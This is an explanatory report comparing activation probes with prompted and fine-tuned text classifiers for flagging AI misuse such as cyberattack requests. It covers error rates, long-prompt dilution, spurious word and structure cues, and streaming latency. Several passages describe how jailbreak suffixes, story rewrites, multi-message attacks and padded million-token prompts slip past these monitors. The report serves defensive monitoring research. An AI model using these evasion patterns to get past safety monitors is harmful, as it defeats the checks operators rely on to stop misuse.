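Many companies would rather not train a text classifier. They can instead give a general-purpose model a description of what to flag and ask it to judge each text. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with three versions of Gemini 2.5 prompted this way, using prompts about cyberattacks. They measured overall performance with a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

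Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%. The probe that the team selected for further experiments had 2.64%, compared with 3.71% for the small Flash Lite model and 6.18% for a mean-pooled linear probe. The team writes at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models, but in the full results Flash and Pro had lower errors than every probe. These results are uncertain enough that the order of the leaders could easily change with another test set. The probes also had an advantage, because the team could tune their thresholds for this measure, while the prompted models answered only yes or no.

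The individual test sets differ much more than the totals:

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| The same kind of request with a known jailbreak, missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story, missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Attacks that develop over several messages, missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |

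The probe was better at detecting harmful requests that used known jailbreaks, such as a string of characters added to the end. This fits Zou and colleagues' early result with nonsense suffixes. Flash was better when the harmful purpose was clear only from a story or from several messages together.

The weakness on stories may have more to do with this probe than with probes in general. A version that differed only in how it combined the token scores missed 23.0% of the story attacks, close to Flash's result. It also flagged almost twice as many of the harmless security questions.

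Combining the two monitors again gave a lower error than using either alone, because they fail on different prompts. Flash decided the cases in which the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low, about 8% of the total, and the probe decided the rest. The error bars are wide here too.

### The measure can decide the winner

The high-stakes study shows how much the result depends on the measure of accuracy. Its probes, on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, are meant to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Such conversations include some misuse but also, for example, requests for medical advice. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, attempts to provoke harmful answers, and requests that involve tools. They compared the probes with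 prompted and fine-tuned text monitors that had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

One measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The best probes averaged above 0.91, about the same as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But when each monitor could flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates so high that no company would interrupt its users based on the flags. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors were good enough to be the only basis for acting against users.

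Single words seemed to cause some of the probe's mistakes. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also fail to flag a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering", or a request for instructions on harassing people that followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The researchers wrote these prompts to find weak spots, so the examples don't show how often the probe fails.

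Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset to the probe's training data improved its performance, and with such examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging for a company that can label some of its own traffic. However, the researchers didn't give the fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so the comparison favours the probe.

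Similar choices may explain why OpenAI's results were more favourable to probes. Tillman and Mossing found that some of their probes outperformed prompting even without such an adjustment. According to the high-stakes study, Tillman and Mossing's training data was closer to their test data, and the study's own team had put more work into optimising the prompts for the text monitors. If so, both results can be right, because poorer prompts and test data that resembles the training data would both favour probes in the comparison.

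### Finding the harmful step in a session

Alfano and colleagues reported the largest lead for a probe. They compared the Iris probe with three general-purpose models, GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model received Reflection AI's cyber policy, a marked chunk and the conversation before it, and scored the chunk from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Iris and Kimi K3 at the looser of the two threshold settings.

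| Test | Iris: harmful cases caught | Iris: harmless cases flagged | Kimi K3: harmful cases caught | Kimi K3: harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 93.1% | 10.8% | 72.7% | 7.2% |
| Whole traces | 94.1% | 5.4% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| Isolated requests | 78.7% | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.9% |

The first row overstates Iris's lead, because Iris also flagged more harmless chunks. The team had set the thresholds to limit false alarms on whole traces, so the monitors had different false-positive rates on chunks. Almost all of the harmless chunks Iris flagged were in traces that contained harm elsewhere, so they had little effect on its false-positive rate for whole traces.

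The comparison is fairer at the stricter setting, where Iris and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged nearly the same share of harmless chunks, 1.59% and 1.57%. Iris caught 65.0% of the harmful chunks, compared with 36.8% for GLM, so the probe was much better at finding the harmful step in this test.

The text monitors were especially weak at detecting harm in what the model itself wrote and did. At the looser setting, Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of the harmful requests but only 67.5% of the harmful assistance, while Iris caught 94.7% and 92.4%.

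The two monitors performed similarly on whole traces, so a company that only wants a list of suspicious sessions would have gained little from the probe at this setting. The probe's lead was larger at the stricter setting, where it caught 80.2% of harmful traces and GLM, the best of the three text monitors, caught 73.3%.

These comparisons favour the probe because the test measured agreement with the same multi-step labelling process that produced the probe's training labels. The text monitors had never trained on those labels and had a single call per chunk, with little time to reason. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can beat a quick classifier of this kind without being better than the slow process that produced the labels.

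Because the model that labelled the chunks was itself reading text, the test can't establish that activations reveal misuse that a careful reader would miss. It does show that a tiny probe can learn to imitate a slow, expensive judge more closely than a large general-purpose model can from written instructions, which is useful to an operator. The researchers also gave the text monitors finished chunks with the boundaries already marked, an advantage they wouldn't have in live use.

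### Single requests

The probe's advantage did not carry over to isolated requests. Reflection AI's team tested this with 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions from CyberSecEval, Meta's collection of cybersecurity tests. The harmful requests were about techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and the harmless questions were ones that models tend to refuse by mistake.

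Iris had the highest AUROC, at 0.962, but all three text monitors ranked requests better than Iris did at false-positive rates below 10%. At roughly equal false-alarm rates, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 74.8% of the harmful requests while flagging 2.3% of the harmless ones, and Iris caught 67.6% while flagging 2.0%. DeepSeek had caught the fewest harmful chunks of any monitor in the main test. The text monitors' leads are modest, and the measurements are uncertain by about a percentage point or more, but all three were ahead of Iris.

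One plausible reason is that a general-purpose model, given a policy, can judge short requests to attack a system well when they come with no history and no tools. Such requests were also unlike most of the probe's training data, which consisted largely of long sessions. The test can't separate these two explanations.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Academic papers often report much higher scores than these. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural-network probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They report F1 scores of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, all public datasets. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and is high only when both are high.

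Although the dataset is called WildJailbreak, the 99.1% score is little evidence of how well the probe detects jailbreaks. The dataset contains both plain and adversarial requests, and the researchers used only the plain ones because they wanted to classify a prompt's intent. The training and test prompts also came from the same collection. A probe can do well on such a test by learning the habits of the people or models that wrote the prompts, and those habits won't appear in a company's traffic.

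F1 also depends on how common harm is in the test. If half of the WildJailbreak test prompts were harmful, the reported precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, in a million conversations of which 100 were harmful, the probe would flag nearly all the harmful ones and about 3,000 harmless ones. Precision would drop to about 3% and F1 to about 6%. If half of the BeaverTails test cases were harmful, the reported figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 15%, which is far too high for automatic blocking.

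The paper's comparison with text classifiers is also weak. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe scored slightly higher than WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, at 81.9%. On BeaverTails it scored slightly lower, 82.7% against 84.4%. But Khatri and colleagues took the other models' scores from earlier papers instead of running the models themselves. They also trained their probe on each dataset's training examples, which can raise F1 by more than a point or two.

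### Choosing a monitor for the task

The case for a probe is strongest when a company has a settled policy, plenty of labelled examples and a need to check every step of a long session. Reflection AI's test met these conditions, and the text monitors in it fell furthest behind on the model's own actions, which an operator of a coding agent most needs to stop. Probes also seem well suited to catching a familiar request wrapped in a known jailbreak.

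A prompted text classifier looks better for single requests when false alarms must be rare, and for harm that has to be pieced together from a story or several messages. An operator can also edit its instructions when the policy changes, and can use it with any model whose text is available. The Iris probe enforces one fixed policy on one model and needs access to that model's activations.

A text classifier fine-tuned on the same million chunks as Iris would be a stronger competitor than any that Alfano and colleagues tested. Anthropic's results suggest that it could close much of the gap with Iris, because Anthropic gave its text classifiers the same kind of training as its probe, and the one built on Haiku did slightly better than the probe. But Anthropic measured whether a monitor flagged an attack at any point, not whether it found the harmful step. Iris might keep its lead at finding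 that step even against a fine-tuned text classifier.

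## Do probes still work on long conversations and unfamiliar traffic?

Developers train a probe on the examples they have, but users may send something quite different, such as an entire code repository or an hours-long conversation. This difference, called a distribution shift, can make a probe that did well in testing nearly useless. The worst failure was on very long prompts, and better probe designs and more varied training data have largely solved it. Probes still miss many attacks that develop over several messages. When false alarms must be rare, they also miss more misuse in real traffic than in synthetic tests.

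### Short training prompts, million-token tests

Kramár and colleagues focused their Gemini study on such shifts. Their probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The team chose this domain partly because it is difficult. Attack requests look much like defensive security work and somewhat like ordinary coding, so a probe that catches them can easily flag legitimate users too.

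The training set had only 3,175 prompts. Of these, 1,928 were short attack requests (under 10,000 tokens), 41 were attacks that developed over several messages, and the rest were harmless.

Every test set differed from the training data. Even the ordinary harmless prompts came from a different Google product. Other test sets contained known jailbreaks, attacks rewritten as stories, and prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. To build the long prompts, the researchers asked Gemini to name public code repositories related to a request, then filled the prompt with code from them. In the attack version, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. With one exception, neither the probes' training data nor the validation data used to set their thresholds contained long prompts.

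### How a long prompt hides a short request

Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long, and a probe gives each of those tokens a logit of +6 and every harmless token −2. The probe averages these logits over the whole prompt, and the operator flags any prompt that scores above 0. The request alone scores +6. Adding 150 harmless tokens lowers the score to 0, so the prompt is no longer flagged. At 10,000 tokens in total, the score is −1.96, almost the same as the −2 that an entirely harmless prompt would get.

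An attention probe, the fixed-query design that Alfano and colleagues also tested, gives some tokens more weight than others, but this helps less as the conversation gets longer. If each harmful token has 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the attack still stands out at 10,000 tokens. At 900,000 tokens, the harmless text outweighs the attack by about 120 to 1.

| Prompt length | Plain average | Attention-weighted average | Highest ten-token average |
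|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (the request alone) | +6.00 | +6.00 | +6.00 |
| 10,000 tokens | −1.96 | +1.41 | +6.00 |
| 900,000 tokens | −2.00 | −1.93 | +6.00 |

Taking a maximum avoids the dilution, because harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower the highest score. In the MultiMax probe that Kramár and colleagues introduced, a small neural network first turns the activations at each token *j* into a shorter vector *y*ⱼ. The probe has several heads, each with its own learned weights *v*ₕ, and each head keeps only its highest-scoring token:

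score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

Because the heads' scores add up, the probe can combine different signs of an attack from different parts of the prompt.

The probe that the team selected for further experiments keeps a little averaging. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average in each window, and uses the highest one. For a single head, if *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j* and αⱼ is its attention weight, the average for the window ending at token *t* is:

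averageₜ = Σⱼ αⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*

Using the maximum score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a 1,000-token prompt would set off the probe about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. The ten-token window reduces this risk. With equal weights, one token scoring +10 and nine scoring −2 average −0.8, which is below the threshold.

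### Error rates by type of shift

The table compares five of the probes. The AlphaEvolve probe's design came from an automated search, and the last column shows the only probe that was also trained on long prompts.

| Test set | Linear, plain average | Attention | Rolling windows (selected) | AlphaEvolve | Attention, long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
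| Ordinary long prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security conversations, flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Attacks over several messages, missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 29.3% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 3.3% |
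| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 35.5% |

The attention probe caught nine in ten short attacks but only about one in eight long ones, as expected from the dilution example. It raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they at one point describe its problem with long prompts as too many false alarms.

Some probes that rely on a maximum failed in the opposite way, by flagging too many harmless prompts. An attention probe trained as usual and then switched to a maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Training with the maximum from the start reduced this to 7.8%, but a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. The exponential moving average from Anthropic's earlier work, which also ends in a maximum, missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts.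 It also flagged 75% of harmless security conversations, so its low miss rate of 5.4% on attacks over several messages means little. Choosing thresholds on short prompts cannot account for the extra false alarms on long ones.

The rolling-window probe avoided both failures, although its 1.2% false-positive rate would still be high for a service that blocks prompts automatically. The team tried giving missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight when choosing seeds and thresholds. This lowered the false-positive rate on long prompts to 0.4%, but the rolling-window design missed 10% of the long attacks and the AlphaEvolve design missed 30%. Whether these probes work well enough on long prompts therefore depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept.

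The long prompts are also artificial. A request to attack a system, placed between unrelated repositories, may stand out more than a harmful step in a long session about one project. Some of the test sets are small. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, where a 3.0% miss rate would be seven prompts, and a set of 61 harmless security conversations.

The design changes helped much less with attacks that develop over several messages. Taking a maximum works when some short passage is suspicious by itself, but in these attacks the earlier messages are harmless or ambiguous. The probe depends on the main model to carry enough of that history into the later activations. The training set also contained only 41 such attacks, so the probe had few examples to learn from.

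### Training data, random seeds and automated search

Training on long prompts cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. The probe also missed somewhat fewer story attacks and attacks over several messages, though slightly more known jailbreaks. But training cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the accelerator chips, so software has to keep moving data in and out. The rolling-window probe came close to the same accuracy without long training prompts, which makes retraining and testing new designs much cheaper.

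The random seed that sets a probe's starting weights can also make the same design, trained on the same data, much better or worse. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. For one design, the typical seed had a test error of 7.6%, the chosen seed 4.5%, and the best seed 2.2%, but the team could identify the best seed only from the test results.

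For most designs, choosing among seeds helped less, with a median gain of 0.3 percentage points. Replacing the plain linear probe with one of the best designs reduced the typical error from 6.4% to less than 3%. Kramár and colleagues think that more varied validation data might help them pick better seeds. This is plausible, because testing on short prompts cannot reveal which seeds will work well on long ones.

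The team also automated the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and builds on the versions that score best. It started from a plain attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers studied two of them closely, and both take a maximum over tokens, much like MultiMax. The better one takes the highest and lowest values of each feature and adds learned gates. Its weighted error was 2.53%, versus 3.53% for the attention probe.

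The AlphaEvolve design is a real improvement over its starting point, but it is not clearly better than the researchers' own rolling-window probe. When they resampled the results to account for differences between random seeds, the rolling-window probe beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time. The search also had help from long prompts, which counted toward the score that guided it, although the probes it produced never trained on any. Some of its apparent early progress probably came from lucky seeds.

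### What a probe may learn instead of harm

A probe can also fail on short, plainly worded requests if it has learned a feature that merely accompanied harm in its training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* on seven open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on the last layer's activations at the final token to tell one collection of harmful prompts apart from the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset.

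The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the collections they were trained on. They caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not in their training data. Using a larger model did not help. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts and 0.4% of the AdvBench prompts.

That probe was trained on a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions. One likely reason it failed on AdvBench is that AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of commands, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would do very well on data like its training set and classify almost everything in AdvBench as harmless.

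Wang and colleagues then ran controlled tests to find out what the probes had learned. They first trained simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases. Most of these were more than 95% accurate on the familiar data, so a probe's high accuracy there is no evidence that it detects harm.

Next, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should score these prompts as harmless, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts so they no longer shared the harmful prompts' structure, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. Both versions were harmless, so the structure must have caused most of the false alarms.

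Individual words caused other false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" The high-stakes probe that reacted to the word "emergency" in a question about a food delivery seems to have had the same weakness.

When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, they were right at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could therefore make a distinction that the probes failed to detect in the activations. Reading a different layer or replacing the probe with a small neural network made little difference. Asking the model about harm may make the relevant information easier to detect in the activations, which would help explain why Tillman and Mossing got good results on unfamiliar data by adding such a question before reading them.

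These tests are strong evidence against one way of training probes but weaker evidence against probes in general. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each collection, and the harmless prompts had little in common with the harmful ones, so the probes could succeed without learning about harm. Some of the altered prompts were also in slightly odd English, which may have affected the scores. The study measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, but a probe's scores on a new collection might all shift to one side of that threshold while still ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. A new threshold would then restore much of the accuracy.

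Google and Reflection AI trained their probes on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Google's Gemini training data included harmless security requests that look like attacks. Reflection AI's Iris training data has harmless and harmful chunks from the same conversation, often in the same style, so style alone is a poor way to tell them apart. The Gemini team's selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 40% to 80% in Wang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different questions, so the gap does not measure the benefit of better training data, but it does suggest that a probe need not react to every alarming word.

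### Synthetic attacks and real traffic

Even with a million labelled chunks, the Iris probe's results depend heavily on the conversation's source. Alfano and colleagues reported results separately for each source at both threshold settings.

| Source of traces | Harmful traces caught, strict | Harmful traces caught, loose | Harmless traces flagged, strict | Harmless traces flagged, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
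| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 97.8% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 92.5% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 89.8% | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 98.1% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

At the stricter setting, the probe missed about 8% of the harmful traces from the synthetic campaign and 27% of those from deployment. It also raised more false alarms on deployment traces. A company that tested only on its own synthetic attacks would have been too optimistic about both. (The 19.3% for Gray Swan is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points.)

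Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, because more than half of the training conversations came from deployment. Real sessions may be more ambiguous, because a real user may never make their purpose clear, while the attacking model in the synthetic campaign starts with a stated goal. The labelling model may also make more mistakes on ambiguous sessions, which would lower the measured recall even when the probe was right.

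Still, training data from the right sources helps a great deal. The researchers trained one probe only on the synthetic campaign and another on a mixture of sources. The mixture raised the partial AUROC for ranking chunks from 0.698 to 0.836 on deployment and vendor traces, and lowered it only from 0.937 to 0.930 on the synthetic traces. Both training sets had a similar number of chunks, so the variety of sources must account for most of the gain.

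Within the synthetic campaign, some differences between training and test sessions barely changed probe scores. In some environments, a language model invents the tool results instead of running the tools. A probe trained only on these simulated sessions scored 0.892 on sessions with working tools, compared with 0.903 for a probe trained on sessions with working tools. Training on direct requests and testing on adversarial ones lowered the score by less than 0.01. Developers can therefore simulate expensive environments, such as a power plant's servers, and lose little accuracy, at least within one campaign.

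In the synthetic campaign, the Iris probe still became worse at ranking chunks as the preceding text grew longer. The other probes and the text classifiers also declined, and Iris outperformed them at every length. Only 29 traces had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them, so the result for the longest sessions is imprecise. The decline may not be due to length alone, since later chunks may also differ in content from earlier ones.

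False alarms on long sessions were less of a problem. Alfano and colleagues ran Iris on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. Some sessions reached 1.02 million tokens, more than four times the length of the longest conversation in the training data. At the looser setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of the sessions. This low rate is encouraging because Iris, much like a probe that takes a maximum, can raise an alarm at any token in a long session. However, most of these sessions probably had little to do with security, and a security company's sessions could produce more false alarms.

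### Retraining for each new model

A probe's weights are specific to one model's activations. Another model's activation vectors may have a different length, and even if the length matches, the same position may carry different information. The developer therefore has to train a new probe and set new thresholds for each new model.

A company with a new model can mostly reuse its old labelled training conversations, just as Reflection AI's team could train Iris on text that other models had written. The company has to run those conversations through the new model, but it does not have to pay for new labels.

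Reusing another model's conversations to train a probe may work slightly less well than collecting new ones. A probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1's traces scored 0.897 on Beam's traces, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's own. A probe trained on Beam's traces did as well on DeepSeek's as one trained on DeepSeek's own. Both models worked in the same kinds of environment, so a new model with new tools or much longer sessions would probably need new examples in addition to the old ones.

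Probe designs can also carry over to other models and tasks, though the best design may depend on the task. Kramár and colleagues retrained their probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model, for a set of public classification tasks with similar training and test data. The plain attention probe and the AlphaEvolve designs performed almost equally well, and the versions that take a maximum did slightly worse. Taking a maximum helps mainly when prompts in use are much longer than the training prompts.

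Neither team tested whether an existing probe still works after a company fine-tunes its model. A small update might barely change the activations, or it might move many probe scores across the threshold. A company could check by running labelled conversations through the updated model and comparing the old probe's recall and false-positive rate with their earlier values.

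## Can a probe stop a streamed response in time, and what does it cost?

A probe adds almost no computation per token, but it can still slow a service down because the software has to collect the activations and may hold text back until the scores arrive. Many alerts come only after the model has started writing harmful text, so whether a user sees that text depends largely on how much of the response the service holds back.

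### Cheap arithmetic, slower service

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, compares the computation needed by a probe and a text classifier. Its example probe reads every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B and has 188,416 weights. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 377,000 operations per token. At the same rate, a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. If the model had twice as many layers, each twice as wide, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations, and the classifier would still need over 5,000 times as many.

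Reflection AI's Iris probe needs about 688,000 operations per token. Beam, the model it monitors, uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes 46 billion operations, so the probe adds about 0.0015% to Beam's computation. Kimi K3, a text monitor in the same study, would need about 300,000 times as many operations as Iris even if it read each token only once.

Some probe designs lose part of this advantage in long conversations. Alfano and colleagues estimate that the probe with full attention over earlier tokens would average about 103 million operations per token in a 200,000-token conversation, 150 times as many as Iris. That is still far less compute than a small text classifier uses.

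These counts leave out much of what slows a server down. At two bytes per number, the vector that Iris reads takes up about 10 kilobytes per token, so a 100,000-token prompt produces about a gigabyte of activations. The serving software has to copy them out of the model's computation, match them to the right one of the dozens of conversations running at once, and fetch the probe's memory for that conversation. The probe either competes with the model for time on the same GPU or runs on another GPU, which requires sending the activations there. The scores then have to reach the software that releases the text.

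Alfano and colleagues measured the combined effect by adding Iris to SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. Beam processed agent sessions on four Nvidia B300 GPUs. The probe either shared one of those GPUs or ran alone on a fifth, and users received each token only after its score arrived. The table gives the results with 64 simultaneous users.

| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
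|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total output | – | −4.8% | −0.6% |
| Change in output per GPU | – | −4.8% | about −20% |
| Median time for a full response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The 4.8% loss is thousands of times larger than the arithmetic alone would account for. About 0.8 percentage points of it come from the measurement, because the team averaged the shared-GPU runs over a slightly longer period. The 0.6% loss may not be real, since output drifted by up to 1.4% even in control runs without a probe.

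Users would notice the delay more than the drop in server throughput. When the probe shared a GPU, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and a full response took 18% longer. With the fifth GPU, it still took 11% longer. Reflection AI's headline figure of 0.6% covers only server throughput, not these delays. Each setup had only two 20-minute runs, so the exact delays are uncertain.

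The fifth GPU is also an expensive way to recover the lost output. A company with a fixed number of GPUs would get about 20% less output per GPU, compared with 4.8% less if the probe shared the model's GPUs. The probe's arithmetic would use only a tiny part of a modern GPU, so one GPU might handle the scoring for several copies of the model, which would make this option much cheaper. Alfano and colleagues did not test this.

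### How early the first alert comes

At the looser threshold, Iris raised its first alert after the first harmful chunk in 795 of the 2,828 harmful test traces and raised none in another 168, together about a third of the traces. A stricter threshold would increase this share, because the score has to rise higher to trigger an alert.

An alert can be late by this measure and still protect the user from harmful text, or the public from a harmful user. The first harmful chunk may be the user's own request. If the probe misses the request but flags the model's reasoning about it, the alert counts as late even though the model has not begun its answer. An alert on the last word of a harmful passage counts as on time because it falls within the chunk, but by then the user may have read nearly all of the passage. Alfano and colleagues don't separate requests from model output in these counts, so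 the counts can't show how much harmful text users would have seen.

In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe flagged 1,171 of the 1,282 attacks that had succeeded before the answer began, and another 24 during the answer. It missed the other 87. A service that acted on the first alert would therefore have shown none of the answer in 91% of these attacks.

Monitoring the answer added little. The estimated attack success rate was 0.56% when alerts both before and during the answer counted, and would have been 0.72% if only those before it had. But these attackers got no feedback from the probe, so they had no reason to hide their purpose from it. If they learned to write requests that the probe scored as harmless, detection would depend more on monitoring the answer, where timing matters most.

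### Holding back text and tool calls

Suppose a response becomes harmful at token 200 and the probe's score crosses the threshold at token 230. If the service shows each token immediately, the user sees at least 31 harmful tokens. If the service holds each token until that token has been scored, as in Reflection AI's test, the user still sees 30, because those tokens scored below the threshold. This kind of holding guarantees only that nobody sees a token that scored above the threshold.

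A longer buffer can let the probe stop the response in time. If the service always stays 40 tokens behind the model, the user has seen only the first 190 tokens when an alert comes at token 230, and the software can discard the rest. At 50 tokens per second, this buffer delays the start of the text by 0.8 seconds. After that, the text appears at the usual speed, so longer responses aren't delayed any further.

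The right buffer length depends on how late the alerts are. Forty tokens would cover the lag from smoothing a probe's scores, such as a moving average adds, but they wouldn't help much when an alert comes a whole chunk late. The Iris test set has about one labelled chunk for every 2,000 tokens. Covering a delay of that size would mean holding back most answers in full. (In a cascade, the service also has to wait for the second classifier's decision on the exchanges that the probe escalates.)

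Harmful tool calls are easier to stop in time than harmful text. Half a recipe for a poison may already be useful to an attacker, but a command has no effect until software runs it. The software has to wait for the complete command anyway, so waiting for one more probe score adds little delay. An alert at any point in the request, the reasoning or the command is early enough to stop that command.

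Holding the current command doesn't undo earlier ones, though. If an agent copies a company's files to an outside server in one call and deletes the originals in the next, an alert on the deletion saves the originals but comes too late to prevent the theft. The 795 late alerts matter most in sessions like this, where the first harmful step may already have taken effect.

### Three other designs

Other methods differ in what they read and when. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a probe from Alibaba that reads the served model's activations and scores every token of the response. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team built and describes in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also scores every token, but it is a separate language model that reads the text. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that decides before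 the answer begins, using the probabilities that the served model assigns to certain opening phrases. Despite its name, this method reads no activations.

| | Kelp | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Prefix Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added parameters | 20 million | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | None |
| What it judges | Each token of the response | The prompt and each token of the response | The prompt |
| Speed | Adds 0.42 ms per token | First flag in the right sentence in 86% of responses | Adds 3.3 to 15.4 ms per prompt |
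| Average F1 | 84.1% on four sets of responses | 79.2% to 81.8% on seven sets of responses, depending on size | 78.6% to 86.1% on five sets of prompts, depending on the served model |

The F1 scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three designs. The speed figures aren't comparable either, because the first and last measure the delay in computing a score, while the middle one measures how close the first flag is to the start of the harm.

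### Kelp

Li and colleagues measured Kelp's delay on the model Qwen3-8B. After a 1,000-token prompt, writing 1,024 tokens took 22.68 seconds without the probe and 23.10 seconds with it, an increase of 1.9%. They ran the model with Transformers, a common research library, rather than the faster software that companies use to serve many people at once. The model took about 22 milliseconds per token, and on a system that took 5 milliseconds, the same delay per token would be an increase of about 8%. Iris's results suggest that copying activations and sharing GPUs could add more delay than the probe's own computation.

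Kelp has a gated memory much like Iris's. To avoid processing a long prompt one token at a time, it condenses the prompt into a summary and uses that as the memory's starting state.

The training labels apply to whole responses, not individual tokens, so Li and colleagues needed another way to train the probe's scores partway through a response. They train it to score the first ten tokens as harmless and to match the response's label on the last ten. In between, they penalise frequent changes in the score and drops from harmful back to harmless. This suits a service that ends the response at the first flag, but is less suitable for an agent session, where the score should fall again once the model refuses and returns to legitimate work.

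The assumption that responses open harmlessly held for Li and colleagues' data. The language model Kimi K2 marked the first harmful word in each response, and it was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of responses. The responses came from chat models with safety training, which may be more likely to begin with a caveat or an introduction. In other test sets, many responses are harmful from the first word. Training the probe on such responses under the same assumption would teach it to ignore the start of the harm.

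Their experiments also show that a probe can classify finished responses well but still perform poorly on streamed ones. A probe with the memory but without the special training had an F1 of 84.3% on one test set when only its score at the last token counted. When a flag on any token counted, as it would in a streaming service, its F1 dropped to 50.9%. Adding the special training raised it to 83.3%, but a simpler probe with that training and no memory reached only 41.2%.

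Streaming raised Kelp's false-positive rate even with both parts in place. On FineHarm, a public dataset of labelled responses, Kelp flagged about 2.0% of harmless responses when only the last token counted and 3.6% when any token could trigger a flag. Recall rose from 98.4% to 99.1%. A service that stops a response at the first flag would have to accept the higher false-positive rate or raise the threshold, which would delay some alerts.

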